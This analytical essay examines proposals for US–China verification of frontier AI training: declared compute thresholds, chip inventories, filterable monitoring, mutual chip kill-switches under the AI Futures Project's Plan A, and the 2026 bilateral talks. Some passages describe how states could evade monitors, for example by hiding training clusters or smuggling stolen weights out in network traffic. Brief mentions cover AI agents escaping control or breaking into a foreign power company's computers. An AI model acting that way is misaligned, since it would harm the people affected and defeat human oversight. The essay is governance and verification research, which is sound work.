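The United States and China have no comparable record of inspecting each other. Both accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they have never had a bilateral arms treaty that opened their military sites to each other. By the time of the Joint Verification Experiment, the Americans and Soviets had been negotiating about test verification for 30 years, and in December 1987 they had signed a treaty that allowed inspections of missile sites. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, thought the experiment's most important result was the change in how the two groups of scientists saw each other. The experiment helped to build trust, but it took place only because relations had already improved.

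Once the leaders had agreed, though, the practical work went quickly, with less than nine months between the first site visits and the second explosion. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest, cites the experiment as a model for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, also looks to past cooperation for lessons and calls for research and development that both countries can trust.

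A first AI trial could use a small model whose code, data and weights are already public, with one training run in each country. A leak from the trial would do little harm. Both sides could also calculate the correct FLOP total for themselves, so they would have an independent answer to check against, which the scientists of 1988 lacked.

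## Two 2026 proposals for a US–China verification agreement

Before two countries can share an instrument, they have to decide what to measure and who will see the result. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on War on the Rocks, describes a specific US–China agreement in order to examine how it might fail. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, an AI safety organisation, published a paper on an earlier stage, in which researchers from both countries work out what they could usefully verify.

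### One declared run and 4,000 unexplained chips

Daley's agreement would require each country to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. It would not limit how far AI development goes. Its purpose is to give each government warning, because a government taken by surprise might respond with a costly emergency effort to catch up. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found signs of a violation, it could ask for access. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

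Daley gives no figures, so the following case is invented. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP. On 1 March an American company declares a training run of that size, which will start on 1 April and use 29,000 of the 40,000 chips at one site for 100 days. It says another 5,000 chips will serve customers and 6,000 will be idle. The secretariat finds all 40,000 chips in its register, and the company sends the secretariat a hash of the training log every day.

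On 1 June the site's meter shows the chips drawing 26.6 megawatts. At 700 watts each, that is 38,000 busy chips, but the company has accounted for only 34,000. The company replies that the other 4,000 are doing classified work for the Pentagon and that it is not allowed to say more.

In 100 days, 4,000 chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the 10^26 threshold, so there may be no violation. But eight sites with the same discrepancy could together exceed the threshold. The Chinese members of the secretariat therefore ask for managed access, meaning a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The Americans offer a job schedule with the names removed, and the Chinese ask for network records as well. If they take six weeks to compromise, the inspectors arrive on 13 July, four days after the declared run ends.

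Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He therefore wants evidence while training is under way, a rapid procedure for challenges, and graduated consequences such as extra inspections or loss of market access. He does not say who would judge ambiguous evidence, which is a serious gap because a body in which each country had an equal vote could deadlock over the 4,000 chips.

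The secretariat's comparison also depends on accurate inventories. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, which Washington could introduce in about a year. They suggest that these checks could also help monitor later agreements, but the checks would not cover chips inside the United States or chips that Huawei makes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats an undeclared facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s as detectable, but acknowledges that this figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. A hidden site of that size would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would leave some time to find it.

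Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if both governments doubt that a small lead would last. With or without a secretariat, a government that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would lose by giving notice.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The Pentagon's 4,000 chips are an example of a general obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arms races waste money, so rivals should prefer to skip the race and agree on its likely outcome. They argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors look everywhere.

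Their model has a host, which might secretly arm, and a monitor. To put invented numbers on it, let everything in dispute be worth 100. Without a deal, the monitor expects to get 60 and the host 30, and the arms race destroys the other 10. A deal saves that 10, and the monitor can offer all of it to the host as a reward for complying. Secret arming costs the host 1. In any one period it has a 20 percent chance of success, which would raise the host's share from 30 to 70. Let d be the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Ignoring the model's small discount on future gains, the host will comply if

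(0.2 + 0.8d) × 10 ≥ 0.2 × 40 − 1.

The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating. The host loses it if the attempt succeeds, since success becomes known, or if the monitor notices a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost. The condition holds when d is at least 62.5 percent. The two states can make a deal without inspections if the monitor's satellites and spies are that good, but the host has to open its sites if they would notice only 30 percent of attempts.

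Openness also has an upper limit. The host could always expel the inspectors and try to arm, which would be worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 1 = 37 to it. A deal must give the host at least that much, which leaves at most 63 for the monitor. If the inspectors' discoveries raised the monitor's expected value from a conflict to 65, it would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. A host that foresees this will refuse the inspections. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of access reveals enough about cheating without teaching the monitor so much else that it would gain more from a conflict than from the deal.

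Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not the spending the trade-off caused, but the individual cases are persuasive. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that concealed weapons work and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the 4,000 chips.

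A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see the ships under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain objected to inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. A government with fewer working chips than its rival believes might refuse a chip inventory for the same reason.

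Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine which technologies make the trade-off severe. One property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals more unrelated secrets. Their study of 24 weapons technologies broadly supports this:

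| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted access |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology, because a large data centre is conspicuous but may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. For a rule on training, AI computing probably belongs nearer the dead zone, because the rule would depend on the work done inside the building. The study does not test this directly. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors, and say that most of the technologies they left out would count as widely used and hard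 to distinguish. No international agreement limits any of those, but they note that states had little to gain from limiting them.

Some opponents reject the comparison with weapons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by National Institute Press. According to an analysis on the website of the same American institute, NIPP, arms control's method of counting and capping does not suit a general-purpose technology, in which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is stronger against a cap than against Daley's agreement, which lets each side train as much as it likes. But his agreement still requires inspectors to look at general-purpose machines, so it does not avoid the problem of secrets.

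### How better monitoring can worsen the bargain

Daley argues that better analysis can worsen the trade-off, even though it might also get more assurance from less data. Even harmless-looking reports can reveal how a laboratory works. If the American company gave the secretariat only a weekly count of busy chips, Chinese analysts could learn more by combining a year of counts with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research. They might estimate, for example, how quickly the laboratory could switch to military work.

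So the company asks to report monthly instead of weekly. The Chinese government can then learn less about compliance, and opponents of the agreement in Beijing cite the uncertainty as a reason to demand inspections. Their demand confirms American fears of spying, and the US government becomes even more reluctant to share data. Better analysis speeds up this cycle because it reveals more from each piece of data.

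The process depends on how much doubt politicians will accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and the long dispute over "decoupling", which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties of decoupling. An AI agreement would face similar arguments over how small a hidden training run its monitors must be able to detect, how fast, and with what probability.

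Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, think domestic politics obstructs agreements only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, so neither side will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. If they are right, a device that protected secrets well would remove much of the opposition. But some opponents would find another reason to doubt the agreement if Gallagher's history is the better guide. The decoupling dispute suggests that negotiators should expect some opponents whom such a device would satisfy and some whom it would not.

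The cycle is not inevitable, however, and applies mainly to data that the host hands over. After 1964, satellite surveillance became good enough to support the first superpower limits on strategic missiles without inspections. Negotiators have also reduced the trade-off by asking for less. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The later proposal limited the most intrusive checks to one factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected and signed the treaty in 1987.

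### Filterability

Daley extends the idea behind that sensor to the whole agreement, as a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. This builds on what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector walks but cannot stop the inspector from looking at something or remembering it later. A fixed camera is easier to control because its direction and resolution can be set in advance. The same article rates AI poorly as a monitoring tool because a host cannot tell what a secret algorithm might extract from the data.

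Hash commitments partly provide filterability. The company knows exactly what it has sent and keeps the log itself, so the secretariat has no raw data to analyse later. A hash's arrival time can still reveal information, so the company should send one at the same hour every day, whether or not the cluster was busy.

Isolated evaluation could help with the 4,000 chips. A program that both governments had inspected would read the classified job records inside the American site and report only whether any job had trained a large model, so the Chinese members would not learn what the Pentagon was doing. They would need further evidence that the records were true, such as re-running a sample of the jobs or the traffic fingerprints that Cankaya and colleagues propose. The evaluation also could not hide the fact that the site does classified work.

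Together, the two methods could protect the contents of a training log fairly well. They do much less for the chip inventory, because the secretariat needs to know how many chips a country has and where they are, and a military planner would like to know the same things. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* makes the same point about a list of military bases, which is also a list of targets. The two methods also don't limit what an inspector notices during a visit. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards filterability against a hostile state as unproven.

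### Revising the threshold

Even a perfectly monitored threshold loses its value as better algorithms and data let a company reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the computation needed halves every h years, a threshold T has to fall after t years to

T × 2^(−t/h)

to cover models of the same ability. Assume, purely for illustration, that it halves every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a model as capable as the one the company declared at 10^26. If the governments had left the threshold alone, the company would not have to declare the new run.

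Lowering the threshold would require more companies to declare their runs and would make hidden runs harder to catch. The site with 10,000 chips that needed 290 days for the original run would need only 36 days for the smaller one. If the threshold kept falling, it would eventually drop below the smallest run the monitors could reliably detect.

A reasoning model can solve harder problems without further training if it does more computation while answering. Daley gives this as a reason to treat the threshold as a temporary warning sign. Counting reinforcement learning and other later stages of training towards the total would help, but the total would still leave out computation used for answering. An agreement might need a second trigger, such as a declaration whenever a model passes an agreed test of dangerous ability.

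Both governments would have to approve a revision, so whichever one benefited from an outdated threshold could block it. The agreement could weaken that veto by lowering the threshold by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments agreed otherwise. To choose the proportion, researchers from the two countries could train small public models every year and measure how much less computation the models needed to reach the same score. The governments could still dispute the figure, because results from small models might not hold for the largest ones.

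The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. That could slow improvements in training methods, so the threshold on scale would remain useful for longer. But a few researchers testing a new algorithm are much harder to detect than a large cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways of checking compliance with such rules, and warns that research on verification could also help people evade it.

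### The Safe AI Forum paper

In the Safe AI Forum paper, Shih and eleven colleagues aim to support dialogue now, in preparation for more capable systems that may require more ambitious arrangements. They do not present a draft treaty. They start from the premise that goals for governing AI have to become concrete claims that somebody can check.

Daley's goal of avoiding surprise shows why this is necessary, because no inspector can check the statement "neither country will surprise the other". "Neither country will secretly train a frontier model" is better, but the two sides could argue about what "secretly" and "frontier" mean. A checkable version might read: "Between 1 January and 31 March, no training run on the registered chips at these 40 sites used more than 10^26 FLOP unless the company had declared it 30 days before it began." A single job record could prove that false. But the claim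 is much narrower than the goal, since it leaves out unregistered chips and capable models trained below the threshold. Negotiators would need to write down those omissions, or politicians might later treat a true claim as proof that the goal had been met.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verifying claims, based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. The names suggest a division according to whether the verifier relies mainly on people, mathematics or equipment. On that reading, the methods available for the claim about the 40 sites would divide roughly as follows:

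| Approach | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors read job schedules and question engineers | They may see unrelated secrets, and staff may mislead them |
| Proof | The company proves that its recorded totals obey the limit without revealing the records | A proof takes a lot of computation and does not cover unrecorded work |
| Infrastructure | Taps, meters and signed reports from chips show what the machines did | Both sides must trust the equipment and know where the sites are |

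The dispute over the 4,000 chips would involve all three. A power meter revealed the discrepancy, a proof might explain it without exposing the Pentagon's work, and people would have to decide what to do if the proof failed.

Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. This assessment is more cautious than the claim that only political will is missing, and it fits the state of the prototypes better.

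The paper also considers how to advance research and development that both countries trust. Two of its authors, Siddiqui and Mindermann, had earlier co-written a paper on the wider question of joint research, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification.

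Daley proposes that, for tests of this kind, the two sides agree beforehand on what a cheat could do, disclose who paid for the work, have independent teams repeat it, and publish the range of uncertainty. A finding that hidden runs of a certain size escaped detection in 20 to 35 percent of trials, for example, would be harder to exaggerate than a statement that evasion is possible. To avoid publishing instructions for cheats, a panel trusted by both governments would keep the sensitive methods secret and release only the conclusions and their uncertainty. The public would have to trust the panel, and a government that distrusted it would probably reject its findings.

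The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a precedent for doing the research first. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of its verification system. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that and proposes short cycles of testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The political opening for an agreement may also come with little notice. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary. Governments could use such an opening only if engineers had already tested the equipment.

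## Plan A: open research and a mutual power to halt chips

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its plan would make nearly all AI research public, whereas Daley's agreement would let companies keep their methods secret. The plan would also give each government the power to shut down the other's newest AI chips. Of the proposals for a US–China agreement, it demands the most from both countries.

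The plan, subtitled *Plan A*, is a year-by-year story. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and nobody builds it until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course and predicts only what would follow if governments adopted it. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

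### From a hurried ban to inspected chips

In the story, the two countries first ban all AI research that needs large amounts of computing power, for about six months in 2029, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the plan's supplements. The ban is crude, but it is a sensible stopgap because each country could enforce it by declaring its chips and admitting inspectors, without giving the other digital access to its computers.

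A permanent system follows. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, lists the system's rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories and buyers such as Google must register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers also need permission to resell chips. Data centres must register and pass inspections of their defences against hackers. Alexander adds on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the two countries would move nearly all their chips to licensed sites, and each side's auditors could inspect the other's sites. Auditors at the factories would check that new chips also went to licensed sites.

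Any site that trained models would enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database. The American 2023 reporting requirement covered similar facts, but only officials received them. It would also have to be possible to prove that the site was running the code it claimed to run, using network taps and sample reruns like those in Cankaya's design. Either government could halt the chips.

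Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years, much less than the five years of serious effort Harack and colleagues had in mind. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the first equipment at less than $10 billion and says monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If that estimate is right, monitoring would meet Cankaya's target.

### What a foreign researcher could see

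Under "total research transparency", a researcher in Shanghai could read the code an American company is using to train its next model and watch the error curve during the run. She could buy computing time at the site and experiment on an intermediate checkpoint, or have an AI search the internal records and write her a report. She could not see the weights or certain training data and settings, and neither could the company's own researchers. American and Chinese monitors at the site would make sure the company recorded its work.

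To protect the weights, the site would be limited to sending out about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for that capacity, and everything they took out would be copied to a free public database. At the full rate, the two-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example could be sent out in 23 days. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. For a model of that size, this would be true only if a thief could hide stolen data in at most about 0.3 percent of the traffic. The speed limit alone would not keep the share that low, though the public database might well do so.

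Total transparency would remove most of the need to keep training logs confidential. A company that had published its log would not need a zero-knowledge proof or an information barrier to vouch for one entry while hiding the rest. The monitors would still need taps and reruns to check that the entries were true.

A public log should also be harder to falsify without getting caught. A company can learn what a small team of auditors checks, but it cannot predict every analysis that competitors, academics and foreign governments might run. In Kokotajlo's example, auditors visit once a month, so a company has a month to misbehave between visits. He also worries that auditors might accept dangerous training as harmless safety research, whereas a rival company would have the expertise and motive to object.

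Ajeya Cotra worked under the current arrangement at METR, which examined the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) writes that each question to the companies needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When its members could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised considerations the group had missed.

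Cotra argues that with full access, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter. Governments could also write looser rules, because competitors would notice when a company broke the spirit of one. That might work well within one country, but between rival countries a loose rule gives an accused state more room to deny that it broke anything.

The transparency plan compares four possible arrangements and estimates how much of the progress in algorithms would leak from each:

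| Arrangement | Who can examine the research | Estimated share leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside the site; others get edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Nothing new to leak |

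Total transparency would not leak all progress, because some of it consists of huge datasets that could not easily leave the site. Filtered transparency would still leak almost half, mainly because researchers go home and remember what they have learned. If these figures are right, total transparency would leak only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency. But the AI Futures Project calls the figures very rough guesses and says that its members are not security experts.

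### How the power to halt chips is meant to work

Because algorithms leak and nobody can uninvent them, Plan A would restrict new ones and allow computing power to keep growing. But if the deal collapsed in 2033, companies could resume the race with far more chips than in 2029. Kokotajlo thinks the final stretch, which would once have taken a year, might then take a month. He therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to be useless if it fails. He calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

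One method, which Baker and colleagues also suggested, is to use chips that need regular approval to keep working. Each country's new chips would depend on a code from the other country. Unlike the hidden off switch that Beijing suspected in the H20, these switches would be known to both countries. Washington would still have to be sure that Chinese engineers had not secretly bypassed the switches in Chinese chips, and both governments would have to worry about hackers.

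Kokotajlo accepts that politicians might distrust such a mechanism, so he also suggests a cruder method. The United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each government could seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably destroy the chips before capture. Seizing the sites would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on data centres in Virginia. The arrangement would also give Mongolia and Canada power over the chips, but Kokotajlo says that other countries could host the data centres if those two refused.

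The threat is supposed to make each government stop any project that terrifies the other. It works only if carrying it out would be worth the cost. Suppose American officials think that a Chinese project has a probability *p* of ending in disaster. Let *D* be the harm to the United States from that disaster, and *C* the harm from losing its own new chips when China retaliates. If halting China's chips would prevent the disaster, it makes sense when

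*p* × *D* > *C*.

If *D* is 100 and *C* is 10, the officials should act when they think disaster is more than 10 percent likely. If the American economy later depends on AI so heavily that *C* rises to 40, the threshold becomes 40 percent. China might then risk continuing, assuming Washington would not wreck its own economy. The researcher Tom Davidson has raised this problem, which gets worse as the deal succeeds and the economy comes to rely on the new chips.

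Kokotajlo replies that halting chips should be very damaging. If it weren't, governments would threaten it in every quarrel over tariffs. He wants ordinary diplomacy to deal with projects that are only somewhat alarming. He concedes that a country might continue its project despite the others' threat to halt chips, but argues that they would let it proceed only if they thought the project was probably safe. That is not very reassuring, because they might be wrong. If governments put the chance of disaster at 5 percent when it was really 50 percent, nobody would halt anything, and the project would have more computing power than it would without the deal.

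Davidson would allow better algorithms but restrict new chips, so that if the deal collapsed, there would be no large stock of unused computing power to release. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because existing safety methods may not work on new kinds of AI, and extra chips would make it easier to use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computation. The choice depends on whether governments would use the power to halt chips. If they would not, Davidson's version looks safer.

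*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, identifies two further sources of instability. China might depend less on AI chips than the United States does, and could then gain by halting everyone's. Governments would also have no equivalent of the radar that detects a nuclear launch. They would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, so each government might suspect that the other would halt chips for some unrelated reason.

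The essay also calls Plan A only half a deal, because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve of the work, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to a ban. Kokotajlo answers that even this would be better than the present situation, and invites critics to propose a better procedure. The invitation is fair, but a government would probably want to see the procedure before it gave power over part of its economy to a rival.

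### Would it create a surveillance state?

Some critics of Plan A call its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander compares the rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and buyers to register and accept inspections. Those controls annoy doctors and patients, but most people outside the industry hardly notice them, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Chip factories should be easier to supervise because there are fewer of them. He guesses that the rules would make AI chips a few percent more expensive.

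Ordinary laptops and phones would need no licence. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and Alexander argues that no government could secretly use that many. If production of consumer devices doubled, governments might have to limit sales or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Plan A would also ban training new models with publicly downloadable weights after 2030, and Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom.

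His comparison is persuasive about the burden on chip owners, but it does not address the privacy of people who use AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the taps would give governments physical access to what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. The essay says that Plan A would allow the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s worldwide to serve customers without keeping records. Another 100 million could offer a weaker form of that protection, and 100 billion would offer none. If the world reached those limits, about one chip in a million would be fully private.

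Kokotajlo replies that the other likely futures would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He adds that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. This concession is a better answer to the objection than the Xanax comparison, but with more private use, auditors could not later rerun work that had left no record.

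### Trade secrets, the American lead and outsiders

The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose total transparency. Cotra agrees that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China.

The companies' losses are part of the transparency plan's purpose, because a company that has to share every discovery has less reason to race for the next one. For example, AI models currently do much of their reasoning in readable text, which helps people supervise them. A company might abandon readable reasoning to gain an advantage, but not if its competitors would immediately get the same advantage. However, according to the supplement, publicity could also discourage research that might embarrass a company, such as tests for bad behaviour in its own models.

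Kokotajlo thinks secrecy protects less of the American lead than people suppose, because Chinese companies copy ideas from American ones and, he assumes, Chinese spies have already penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Even if he is right about the spies, stolen fragments are worth less than a complete and searchable record. China may not want the deal either. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Beijing might not believe it needs such an invasive agreement to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo accepts that his argument that the deal serves China's interest would be much weaker if China caught up, but says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

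Published research would also help countries outside the agreement, and secret projects inside it. Plan A's main answer is that research is of limited use without chips, and that the two governments would control who could buy them. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the large open projects could do it in months, so the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a good argument against racing, but it does not show the deal would be safe. *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing.

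### Decision-makers and political will

Even if every log were public, officials could explain away signs of danger in them. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He imagines that a new president strongly favours AI and researchers have made real progress on safety. American companies then say they can build superintelligence safely, and other governments are uneasy but not frightened enough to halt the chips. Plan A would let rivals and independent scientists challenge the companies' case in public, but the president could still ignore their warnings. Kokotajlo says that anyone who considers this risk too great should support a complete shutdown instead.

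Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would make it more compelling. Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She thinks such a system could achieve a lot, but that anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems can be trusted.

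Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, instead of the roughly equal split he believes they have now. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent. American officials could enforce the rule without China's consent, and with only a rough check of what each data centre was doing. But China would have little evidence beyond the US government's assurances that the companies were obeying.

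## The US–China talks of 2026 and the obstacles to trust

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither government had publicly committed to showing the other any training logs.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first talks specifically on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspector checks that promise, but it may hold anyway, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear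 war. But a state could gain a great deal by breaking a promise to limit AI training.

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the governments later created a Board of Trade. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel, including an emergency hotline, and wanted a common view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)).

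Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington, and the White House announced it on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both governments:

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
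| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

Neither passage mentions verification, audits or training, and neither defines an incident. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use the term. This difference matters little for a dialogue but could matter a lot in a binding agreement, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

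### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the closest the talks had come to an audit, but a laboratory can explain how it tests models without showing anyone the results, let alone the training records.

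Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

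The two accounts differ greatly, since Bessent described a rule for armed forces and Xinhua described a general aim. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that even Bessent's version leaves open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A training log would help little, because it shows how a model learned, not who approved an attack.

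It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation might count. But five days after the summit, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, with a caption that still described the next round as due in November. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as November 27 in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, there appeared to be no public report of a meeting that day or of any result.

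Because the talks about runaway agents go through a trade channel, a quarrel over tariffs could hold them up. The two countries' truce on trade measures expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington has proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods that could rise to 40 percent if trade talks fail, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). The trade channel also has an advantage, since Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which a committee of technical experts might not have.

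### What a government must know to send a warning

If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Washington could not warn Beijing until the American company noticed the break-in, traced it to its own agents and told the US government. An official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

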